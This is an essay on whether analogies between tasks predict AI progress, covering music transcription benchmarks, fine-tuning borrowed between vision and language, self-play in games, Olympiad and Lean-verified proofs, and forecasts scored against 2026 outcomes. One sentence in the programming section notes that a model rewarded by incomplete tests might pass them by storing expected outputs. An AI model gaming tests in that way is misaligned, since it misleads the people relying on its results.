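The market on Manifold at one point gave a 26% chance that human-level music transcription would exist in 2024. The market's creator tested three tools in April 2025. One showed only chords in its free version. Another produced something "only just recognisable" as the song, mostly because of its chord progression. AnthemScore did best, but it missed many notes that were visible in a plot of the sound's frequencies.

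The test was not thorough, because the creator used free versions, two of them limited to 30-second clips, and did not try research systems such as YourMT3+, an improved version of MT3. These limitations probably made no difference to the result. *YourMT3+* (2024) described the field as short of fully labelled data, and the system later did poorly on real songs.

A larger problem with the original comment on Manifold was its premise that nobody seemed to be working on music transcription, when researchers had been trying to automate it for about four decades. In 2019, Benetos and colleagues listed AnthemScore among the commonly used commercial programs. Had the creator known this, the resemblance to speech recognition would have been a reason to ask why all those attempts had not worked as well.

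Research systems were improving by then, but slowly. In a 2025 competition, two of the eight teams with valid entries beat MT3 (Chaturvedi, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Multi-Instrument Music Transcription*). The winner scored 60 and MT3 scored 39. A note counted as correct if it had the right pitch and instrument and started within 50 milliseconds of the true time.

These scores came from fairly easy music. Five composers wrote 76 short pieces for the competition, with at most three instruments each, moderate tempos and no trills, grace notes or swing. The organisers synthesised the audio, so the systems did not have to handle real rooms or players. Even so, the winner's precision fell from 91% on solo pieces to 46% on pieces with three instruments, and MT3's fell from 55% to 25%. There were only six solo pieces, but the drops are large and suggest that mixing instruments in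 itself makes transcription harder.

Chaturvedi and colleagues concluded that a lack of data fundamentally limits performance, noting that nearly all the best systems used the same ten datasets. Their results only partly support this, because better methods could evidently still raise scores without more labelled data. The winner beat MT3 by 21 points with much the same labelled data, starting from a network pretrained on unlabelled music, which is plentiful. The second-ranked system, a version of YourMT3+, scored 59 with a different design and by combining instrument parts from different datasets into new training examples.

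### What 11,000 hours of real music changed

In July 2026, Rouard, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *MuScriptor*, used 170,000 labelled real recordings, totalling more than 11,000 hours and ranging from classical music to heavy metal. That is about 46 times as much real audio as MT3 had, but less than 2% of what Whisper had. Most of the labels came from matching recordings with existing digital scores from the web. Software stretched or compressed the timing of each score until it fitted the recording, and the researchers discarded pairs that fitted badly.

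Their main measure, *Multi F1*, is strict. A note counts as correct only if

- its pitch is right,
- it starts within 50 milliseconds of the true start,
- it ends within 50 milliseconds of the true end, or within 20% of the note's length if that is longer, and
- the model assigns it to the right instrument.

Drum hits have no meaningful end, so only their start times and drum types matter. A note that is correct except for its instrument counts as both a missed note and a wrong one.

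The researchers trained the model first on synthetic audio generated from 1.45 million MIDI files, then on the real recordings, and finally with reinforcement learning on 300 recordings whose labels they had checked by hand. To calculate the reward, they compared eight of the model's transcriptions of each five-second excerpt with the correct notes.

| System | Start-time F1 | Multi F1 |
|---|---|---|
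| YourMT3+ | 32.5 | 21.9 |
| MuScriptor, synthetic audio only | 34.5 | 16.2 |
| With real recordings added | 54.4 | 41.7 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 60.4 | 48.2 |

The table shows the better of two settings for each stage. When trained only on synthetic audio, MuScriptor scored lower than the earlier system on Multi F1, and adding real recordings more than doubled its score. The final gain of 6.5 points is harder to interpret because the 300 recordings also had cleaner labels than the rest.

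Another experiment suggests that the first few real recordings mattered most. Its score counts a note as correct if the pitch, start and end are right, regardless of instrument. The model scored about 16 after training on synthetic audio alone. Adding 1% of the real recordings, or roughly 110 hours, raised this to 33.4, and adding all of them raised it to 42.3. Without synthetic audio, the model scored 9.9 with 1% of the real recordings and 41 with all of them. Synthetic audio was therefore a good substitute for most of the real data, but not all of it. MT3 had more than 110 hours of real recordings, but most of them were solo piano.

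With this much data, larger models also became worthwhile. When Rouard and colleagues trained only on real recordings, increasing the model from 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised the Multi F1 score from 35.2 to 40.5.

The score of 48.2 somewhat overstates how well MuScriptor transcribes music. The 372 test recordings came from the same private collection as the training data, and the researchers gave MuScriptor a list of the instruments in each recording. In a related test, that information raised the score by about two points. The researchers also removed notes that overlapped with another note of the same pitch on the same instrument, because the model's output format cannot represent them. Keeping those notes lowers the score to 42.0.

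MuScriptor did much less well on other datasets. It beat YourMT3+ on six of eight outside test sets, but its average Multi F1 across them was only 26.2, compared with 20.9 for YourMT3+. On popular music, the two scored 25.6 and 19.1. Imprecise labels may explain some of this, since it is hard to tell exactly when a note begins in choral singing, for example. Still, most of the large gain on the private test set did not carry over to the outside sets, similar to what happened with piano.

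### Whether the analogy was wrong or only early

The analogy was wrong as a forecast for 2024. It was more accurate about method, because the Transformers that worked for speech also work for music once they have suitable examples. But although both tasks turn a sound file into symbols, that similarity doesn't show how many examples exist for each, and the number of examples did much to determine when AI would master them.

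After MuScriptor, *SheetSage2* (2026) described a system that uses synthetic supervision to write lead sheets, which give a song's melody and chords. The system scored 83 for sung melodies in a set of pop songs, while MuScriptor scored 47 and sometimes added a second voice that wasn't there. Transcribing one melody is a narrower task than transcribing a whole band, and AI seems to be mastering it sooner.

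In November, kobimusic's *introducing dettato* (2026) presented an open model about 65 times smaller than MuScriptor and trained without any copyrighted recordings. On three outside test sets, it averaged 60.8 on a mix of measures that ignore which instrument played each note, except for drums, compared with 47.4 for MuScriptor and 45.7 for YourMT3+. This counts against the idea that accurate transcription requires a huge private collection of commercial music, and a forecaster who assumed it did would have been too pessimistic. Freely licensed recordings could still have supplied real audio.

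It is hard to say how close these music systems come to the market's standard. Whisper's developers compared it directly with professional transcribers, whereas these music evaluations compare programs with one another. A musician writing out a song might also score badly on Multi F1, because written notes do not record timing to the nearest 50 milliseconds. A system could also find every note and still fail to produce readable music, which requires working out the key, the beat and the bars. The program that Hein tried, for example, struggled with time signatures even in simple pieces. Given the scores on outside recordings, though, current systems would probably still fail to transcribe a dense metal song accurately.

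As the traders on Manifold suspected, low demand probably contributed to the delay. Chaturvedi and colleagues list weak incentives for researchers among the reasons for slow progress. Maman and Bermano had already used the technique behind MuScriptor's labels in 2022, when they trained a transcription model on automatically aligned scores, but they worked on a smaller scale and didn't release the final model. If about 110 hours of varied real music can double a model's score, a well-funded laboratory could probably have made much of this progress several years earlier. Grace and colleagues asked what a laboratory could do if it tried, so the forecast was less wrong by their standard than the market's result suggests.

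Poor results may also have kept demand low. Hein did not expect anyone to want inaccurate sheet music, because a musician skilled enough to correct it would not need the program. People who want notes to edit on a computer can tolerate more mistakes, and the music-making service BandLab already offers them transcription. *Harmonica* (2026) describes the small model BandLab uses to convert its users' recordings into MIDI.

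## Transfer of method: vision and language

Music transcription researchers borrowed the Transformer from language processing and began to get good results once they had enough suitable recordings. Researchers in computer vision and language processing have exchanged methods on a much larger scale. Around 2018, language researchers adopted vision researchers' practice of reusing trained networks. By 2025, some vision researchers expected their field to move towards a single general-purpose model, as language processing had.

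Here, a method's *recipe* means its network architecture, its training objective and the practice of scaling up the model and its data. Its *capability level* is how well the resulting system does a task. A recipe can transfer to a new field and still produce a system worse than what people there already use, so forecasters should say which of the two they expect to transfer.

### What vision researchers did with ImageNet

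ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used in a competition to recognise what a picture shows. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton performed 41% better than its nearest competitor. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (The Gradient, 2018), the language researcher Sebastian Ruder described a second breakthrough of similar importance. Researchers found that they could use such a network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, as the starting point for other visual tasks.

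A network trained on ImageNet learns to detect edges in its early layers and patterns and parts of objects in its later ones, and these are useful for almost any visual task. A researcher with few labelled pictures could therefore keep most of the network and retrain only the last layer or layers, a technique called *fine-tuning*. By 2014, fine-tuning could give good results with a single positive example per category. The same weights later helped to outline objects, estimate people's poses and recognise what happens in videos.

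Language researchers had only a weak version of this. From 2013 they downloaded *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent words, and used them as the first layer of a network, but they still had to train the other layers from scratch. Ruder compared this to starting a vision network with only the ability to detect edges.

### Ruder's forecast and the evidence for it

Ruder asked what an "ImageNet for language" would be. It would need millions of examples and would have to represent the problems of the field. Large labelled datasets existed, such as one of 40 million pairs of English and French sentences, but he preferred *language modelling*, in which a network predicts the next word, because any text already contains the answers. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a model has to choose a word that fits both the grammar and the contrast that "but" signals.

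He thought it "very likely that in a year's time" practitioners would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors. Part of his evidence was ULMFiT, a method that Howard and Ruder (2018) had tested on six datasets in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They first trained a network to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles. They then continued this training on text from the target task, such as film reviews, and finally added new layers and trained the network to classify the text.

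| Dataset | Labelled training examples | Previous best error | ULMFiT error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG (news topics) | 120,000 | 6.57% | 5.01% | 23.7% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 25,000 | 5.9% | 4.6% | 22% |
| Yelp (two ratings) | 560,000 | 2.64% | 2.16% | 18.2% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 560,000 | 0.84% | 0.80% | 4.8% |
| Yelp (five ratings) | 650,000 | 30.58% | 29.98% | 2.0% |
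| TREC-6 (types of question) | 5,500 | 3.9% | 3.6% | Not significant |

According to the paper's abstract, ULMFiT cut errors by 18–24% on most datasets, but the detailed results show reductions of that size on three of the six.

According to the abstract, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples also matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. This held for film reviews when ULMFiT was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. With only the 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained on 10 times as many. Pretraining helped most where labels were scarce. It nearly halved the error rate on the small set of questions (from 10.7% to 5.7%) but hardly changed it on the news articles (from 5.5% to 5.4%).

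The vision technique had to be adapted for language. When Howard and Ruder retrained only the last layer, as was standard in vision, the network misclassified 16.1% of the questions. A network trained from scratch misclassified 13.4%, and the full ULMFiT method 5.7%. Much of their contribution was in fine-tuning details such as adjusting the lower layers more slowly than the upper ones and bringing layers into training one at a time. Without these steps, a network tended to lose what it had learned in pretraining.

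### What came true

Ruder was right about the direction. In October 2018, Google released BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers adopted widely. By 2025, general language models had replaced most of the specialised ones (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*). The one-year date is harder to check because Ruder did not say how many practitioners would have to switch.

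His forecast was also easier than it looks, because ULMFiT and two similar systems had already beaten the best existing results on a range of language tasks. He was predicting how fast people would adopt a method that worked. It would have been harder to predict in 2014, from the success of fine-tuning in vision, that language would follow. A forecaster who did so would have been right about the general approach but would have had to wait about four years, or six counting from the 2012 competition. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le tried fine-tuning a language model in 2015, but their method needed millions of documents from the target domain to perform well.

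Taking the analogy literally would have meant choosing the wrong training data. People had labelled ImageNet's pictures, so the obvious counterpart was a large set of sentences with answers supplied by people. One team tried something similar in 2017, pretraining a network on 7 million translated sentence pairs. Its error rate on the film reviews was 8.2%, compared with ULMFiT's 4.6%, although the two methods also differed in how they reused the pretrained network. Ruder avoided this mistake by asking what had made ImageNet useful instead of looking for a dataset that resembled it.

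Later language models were also more general than the analogy suggested. A network pretrained on ImageNet still needs labelled examples and retraining for each new task, but these models could do many new tasks from a written instruction alone, including programming and mathematics, which are very different from sorting film reviews. Ruder had expected a single model to be poorly suited to some tasks, and thought that most common-sense knowledge would be difficult to learn from text alone.

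### The argument that vision will follow language

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew the analogy in the other direction, from language to vision. Language models became general after companies trained large networks to continue text from the web. Video generators are also large networks, trained to produce video like that found on the web. In 2025 vision had excellent specialised systems for tasks such as detecting objects, much as language had separate systems for translation and summarising a few years earlier. The researchers therefore expected video models to become general-purpose vision models.

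The study tested this by giving Google's Veo models a picture as the first frame of a video and a written instruction. For edge detection, for example, the instruction was to turn the edges into black outlines while everything else faded away. The models were not trained for these particular tasks, a setting known as *zero-shot*. The study examined 62 tasks informally and measured scores on seven.

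Veo 3 was much better than Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% and Veo 2 solved 14%. But Veo 3 scored 0.77 for edge detection, again with ten attempts, while the best specialised system scored 0.90. It also trailed a specialised system at *segmentation*, marking the pixels that belong to each object. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape, both Veo models did worse than random guessing.

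Allowing ten attempts makes a large difference. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 78% chance of at least one success in ten would mean that

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78, so p ≈ 0.14.

A single attempt would then succeed only about one time in seven. The true rate is probably higher, because some mazes are easier than others. The language model that rewrites users' prompts before they reach Veo probably also solved some of the informal tasks, such as the Sudoku puzzles. But for the mazes, Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model could not reliably find the path from the picture alone.

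"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" predicted that video models would probably replace most specialised vision models once they were cheap and reliable enough, but it gave no date. Specialised models were still better at the time. The paper replied that GPT-3, an early general language model, had also been expensive to run and much worse than specialised models on many tasks. GPT-3 shows that a general model can start behind and still win, but it is weak evidence that video models will, since plenty of methods start behind and stay there. The rapid improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 is better evidence.

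### Perception in 2026

The forecast soon looked accurate for *perception*, the task of extracting information that is already in a picture. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of data from vision tasks to the training of Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. The resulting model, Vision Banana, answers with pictures. For example, when asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, it produces an image in which software can find the skateboard by looking for yellow pixels.

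The table gives Vision Banana's scores on three segmentation benchmarks (higher is better). Some of the specialised systems had trained on examples from the benchmark they were tested on, while Vision Banana and the other specialised systems had not.

| Benchmark | Vision Banana | Best specialist without benchmark training | Best specialist with benchmark training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
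| Objects described in words (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Separate objects of one kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |

Vision Banana was therefore the best choice for someone with no suitable examples, but other models did much better for someone who had them. It generates images rather than videos and needed some extra training, so its success only partly matches what Wiedemer and colleagues predicted.

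Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, tested the same idea with a video generator. They fine-tuned it on about 8,000 synthetic videos to estimate how far away each point in a scene is. Its average relative error on three benchmarks was 0.071, compared with 0.067 for the best specialised model, which was trained on about 3 million videos. This comparison leaves out the enormous amount of video used to pretrain the generator, but the method is designed to take advantage of that pretraining, which needs no depth labels.

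After fine-tuning on the same 7,500 videos, a small version of the generator had an error of 0.122, while a network of similar size pretrained to fill in hidden parts of videos had an error of 0.154. Learning to generate video seems to teach a network more about depth, although the two networks may also have been pretrained on different videos.

Building a single model for every task was harder. Training one network on several tasks at once improved some results and worsened others. Performance at locating people's joints in three dimensions dropped severely when that task was added to the training. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues still described computer vision as in its "specialized model" stage.

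### Visual reasoning in 2026

The evidence was much less favourable for visual reasoning, where a model has to work something out instead of just reporting what it sees. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) tested several video models on 59 problems, ranging from geometry to reading charts. An AI grader scored each video from 0 to 4. The best model, OpenAI's Sora 2, averaged 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Kling produced the steadiest pictures but had the lowest overall score, 0.64, so a convincing video is little evidence of correct reasoning.

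The researchers concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners. This conflicts only partly with the Veo results, because the researchers averaged six attempts at each problem, while the Veo maze result counted the best of ten. Their benchmark was also small, and AI graders make mistakes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *VBVR-Pro* that a newer version of the grader used in the benchmark gave 93% of videos a different score the second time it graded them, though the difference was usually small.

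Later tests replaced the AI grader with fixed rules. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), people scored 0.974 out of 1 on a set of visual puzzles, while Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480. The researchers then trained an open video model on similar puzzles. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.623 with 100,000 training examples and to 0.689 with 200,000, but was 0.685 with 500,000, still well below the human score. They trained only a small set of added weights, which may partly explain the plateau.

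Xu and colleagues made a harder version with 100 kinds of puzzle. In *Solve Vision with Code* (November 2026), Luo, Yu and colleagues gave the same puzzles to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. Each agent received the same first frame and instruction as a video model but had to write a program that drew the answer video. It had one attempt and could not use an image or video generator.

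| System | How it makes the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (in Codex) | Writes a program | 0.923 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (in Claude Code) | Writes a program | 0.894 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (in Gemini CLI) | Writes a program | 0.893 |
| Wan 2.2, trained on similar puzzles | Generates video | 0.670 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Generates images | 0.564 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Generates video | 0.499 |
| Veo 3.1 | Generates video | 0.309 |

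After training on half of the 100 kinds of puzzle, Wan 2.2 scored 0.808 on those and 0.532 on the rest.

These puzzles suit programs because the first frame and the instruction usually determine the right answer exactly. Luo and colleagues caution that the agents' lead is inflated on perception puzzles, where code can measure shapes and colours precisely. The lead was smallest on puzzles about moving or rotating objects. A program would also help much less in predicting how a real shirt folds. But Wiedemer and colleagues had cited results on mazes and symmetry puzzles as evidence that video models were learning to reason, and language models did far better on such puzzles without generating any video.

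### Whether a shared recipe predicts arrival

Hsu correctly predicted when computers would play Go at champion level but was wrong about the method. The analogies between vision and language predicted methods better than they predicted dates. In both fields, researchers tried the method borrowed from the other years before it produced the best results. Dai and Le fine-tuned a language model in 2015, three years before ULMFiT. Gabeur and colleagues note that early attempts at generative pretraining for vision, dating back to at least 2020, improved with scale but lagged behind other methods. A forecaster who knew only that a method had worked in the neighbouring field could not have told the early attempts from the successful ones.

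The lag from vision to language was also a poor guide to the lag from language to vision. Fine-tuning took about four years to go from vision to language. The same lag after GPT-3's publication in 2020 would have predicted a general-purpose vision model in 2024, but Wang and colleagues were still waiting for one in 2026.

Even when a method works, it does not determine how capable the resulting model will be. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) applied much the same method as Vision Banana to freely available image generators. The resulting models were competitive, but their main limitation was that the generators they started from were worse at perception than Nano Banana Pro. Scores on the harder puzzles varied even more. Before any special training, video generators scored from 0.054 to 0.499, though all were large networks trained to generate video.

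Whether two methods match also depends on how loosely a forecaster describes them. When researchers moved from vision to language, they kept the idea of pretraining and fine-tuning but replaced the architecture and the labels. When they moved back to vision, they kept the idea of learning to generate web data, but many video models learn by removing noise from videos instead of predicting what comes next. A forecaster can make almost any two methods match by leaving out enough detail, but a description that loose is little help in estimating how much work remains.

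The most useful sign in these cases was a result on the target task itself. Ruder could cite a borrowed method that had already beaten the best language systems, and his forecast soon came true. Wiedemer and colleagues could cite only rapid improvement by a model that still performed worse than specialist models. A forecaster scoring *method transfer* as a feature of a task analogy should therefore give some credit if the method works on the source task, but much more if an early version already beats existing methods on the target task.

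## Checkable answers: games, mathematics and programming

The vision and language models learned mostly from pictures and text that people had already made. A program learning a board game can produce its own training data, because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Formal mathematics has strict rules too, so some forecasters expected AI to master it in a similar way.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned

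AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, without the human games that AlphaGo had trained on. In December 2017 AlphaZero used almost the same procedure to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

AlphaZero starts with the rules and a neural network whose weights are random. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each legal move and a number v that estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

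1. In each position, the program explores several hundred continuations, favouring moves that have a high p or have led to positions with a high v.
2. It converts the number of times it explored each move into new probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because they include what the search found.
3. It chooses a move using π and plays on against itself until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
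4. It adjusts the weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the last step reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over the legal moves. If the network estimated 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the estimate for similar positions. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round.

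AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play three games as different as chess, shogi and Go.

Self-play works this well because the rules are exact, so a computer can simulate millions of games without human players. It can also determine each result with certainty and almost no effort, whereas speech recognition needed transcripts. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the results stay informative as the learner improves.

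### From games to proofs

A formal proof is written precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean is the best-known language for writing such proofs. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which is far more stringent than asking a language model whether an argument looks convincing.

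Proving a theorem in Lean therefore resembles a game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a line of code, and the program wins when nothing remains. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Christian Szegedy argued that AI could learn general mathematical reasoning by translating written mathematics into formal language.

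Hesse's way of setting out an analogy shows where this one is weak:

| Go or chess | Proof in Lean | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The rules decide who won | The checker decides whether the proof is valid | Positive |
| A limited list of legal moves | No limit on the possible next lines | Negative |
| An equally strong opponent | No opponent | Negative |
| Every game creates new practice | Enough problems of suitable difficulty? | Neutral |

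The missing opponent matters most. A game that either side is equally likely to win yields one bit of information. If a prover succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the result of an attempt yields on average only

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits,

and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing from the checker's verdict. A perfect verifier is of little use for training on a problem that is far too hard.

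### The Olympiad bet

Optimists and sceptics stated probabilities in advance for how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave gold a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests.

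Christiano called this a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. He thought the hardest problems looked very hard for machines, but that a machine might win gold in a lucky year. A former Olympiad medallist agreed in the comments. In 2015, specialised solvers might have scored 35 points by solving the five easier problems, even if they were nowhere near solving the sixth.

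The same commenter drew their own analogy between tasks. They cited AlphaCode, a system that solved programming-contest problems, and gave AI a better than 50% chance of being able to solve the easier kind of Olympiad combinatorics problem (about counting and arranging things) by 2024.

AI reached the silver standard in 2024 and gold in 2025, and Christiano confirmed he had lost. The *Brier score* of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Christiano scored (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85 and Yudkowsky about 0.71, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky won, but he had not said that gold was likely. Early traders on Manifold did better, since one reported betting the market down from 58% to 40%.

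Christiano's 4% forecast held up only because of how he had defined "hardest". He normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed, but failed on both combinatorics problems, including problem 3. In 2025 the models failed on problem 6, which was combinatorics that year. How hard people found the problems was evidently a poor guide to the order in which AI would solve them.

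### Forecasts about famous theorems

AI soon moved on to problems that no person had solved. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September it announced a solution to one of the seven $1 million Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

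Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts these events and some of the forecasts that preceded them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds the estimate from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The two earliest forecasts below come from the blogger jessicata's yearly review of AI predictions.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Outcome |
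|---|---|---|---|
| Aidan McLau | 2024 | 60% that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium problem in 2025 | First one solved September 2026 |
| Victor Taelin | 2024 | By the end of 2025, his company's AI proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | False |
| Terence Tao | 2026 | An AI-assisted Riemann proof might come in 2050 | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10% that another Millennium problem is solved by the end of the year | Happened |
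| Metaculus | 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved in 2035 | November 2026 |

McLau's optimistic 2024 forecast was about eight months too early. A week before the announcement in 2026, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, nine years too late, and in July it had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

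Most of these forecasts came without an argument, so they test optimism about mathematics more than the comparison with games. Tao, however, gave a reason in March for thinking the Riemann hypothesis hard, saying that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. That may well be true of Alpöge's proof, which seems to draw on much of modern number theory. As with Fotland's forecast about Go, a fairly good description of the difficulty was little help in estimating how long it would last.

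### What the formal verifier contributed

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof most closely matched the prediction based on the games analogy. A language model translated a large collection of written problems into Lean, and these problems gave AlphaProof the practice that a game player gets from an opponent. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and disproofs, and learned from each one that Lean accepted. During the 2024 Olympiad, it also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on them.

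At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems, finishing one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written shortly before the 2025 contest, reported that the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of six problems on a similar American contest. A forecaster who trusted the comparison with games would have expected a formal system to be the first AI to win gold.

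Language models writing in prose reached a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said the company's model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and did not use a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei also said that proofs several pages long were hard to verify, and that training for them required going beyond clear-cut, checkable rewards. Google DeepMind reached the same score, also in prose. In 2026 several systems scored a perfect 42.

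Lean's clearest role in the theorems of 2026 was to check the finished work. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result both in prose and in Lean, but the two proofs differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that one estimate requires four extra derivatives in the prose proof and five in the Lean proof, because the arguments differ. They also found that a bound on fluid pressure differs in both its statement and its proof.

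They show with a simple example how this can happen. Someone claims that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and argues that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0.

The claim is true but the proof is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the supposed factorisation gives −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot to translate the faulty proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the argument the user had written. The researchers claimed only that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof could not show that the written proof was correct, not that the written proof was wrong.

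The Riemann proof existed only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after confirming that

- the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis,
- the code compiles,
- the code proves that exact statement, and
- several independent checkers accept the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one of those checkers took less than 28 minutes. By comparison, an expert had been reading Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft of a proof for months, and readers using AI reported problems with it about eight hours after it became public.

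In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes a search for ideas more than a search through lines of Lean. He had wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

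The games analogy therefore led to the correct prediction that AI would become good at mathematics, but partly for the wrong reason. In its strongest version, the analogy implied that success would come from systems like AlphaProof, which are trained with rewards from a formal checker. General-purpose language models overtook that approach within a year. Checking still mattered in a looser sense. Developers can train a language model on problems with known numerical answers, using a simple program to compare the model's answers with the correct ones. Formal feedback may also have helped to train the models behind the theorems of 2026. A reliable final check also let people accept results that would have taken years to referee. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on fluid equations, held back one result because its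 Lean verification had not finished.

### Programming and incomplete tests

Programmers usually check code by running it on examples with known results. These tests are fast and automatic, so they can supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but they cover only some of the possible inputs. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that 50 random tests all miss the fault is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

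A model trained on those tests would get full marks for the faulty program more than half the time. It might also learn to pass the tests without doing the task, for instance by storing the expected outputs. A Lean proof can cover every input, but someone still has to correctly specify what the program should do.

Forecasts about programming are also harder to judge. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata rated this false "in the relevant sense", and commenters disagreed about whether the 90% referred to lines of code, code merged at large companies or economically useful code.

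### Ease of checking as a predictor

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

 

He listed five properties that make checking easy: people agree on what counts as a good answer, checking is fast, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check gives a score rather than just a pass or fail. A proof in Lean has the first four but not the fifth, because a nearly correct proof simply fails.

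Forecasts from January 2026 allow a rough test. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, named two milestones for each of five kinds of task, an easier one with about an 80% chance of being met during the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The author scored the forecasts in August.

| Task | Easier milestone | By August | Harder milestone | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
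| Mathematics | Hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Met | Paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
| Making games | Passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not met |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Close | Festival-quality short film | Not met |
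| Organising | Child's birthday party | Unclear | Wedding with 100 guests | Far from met |

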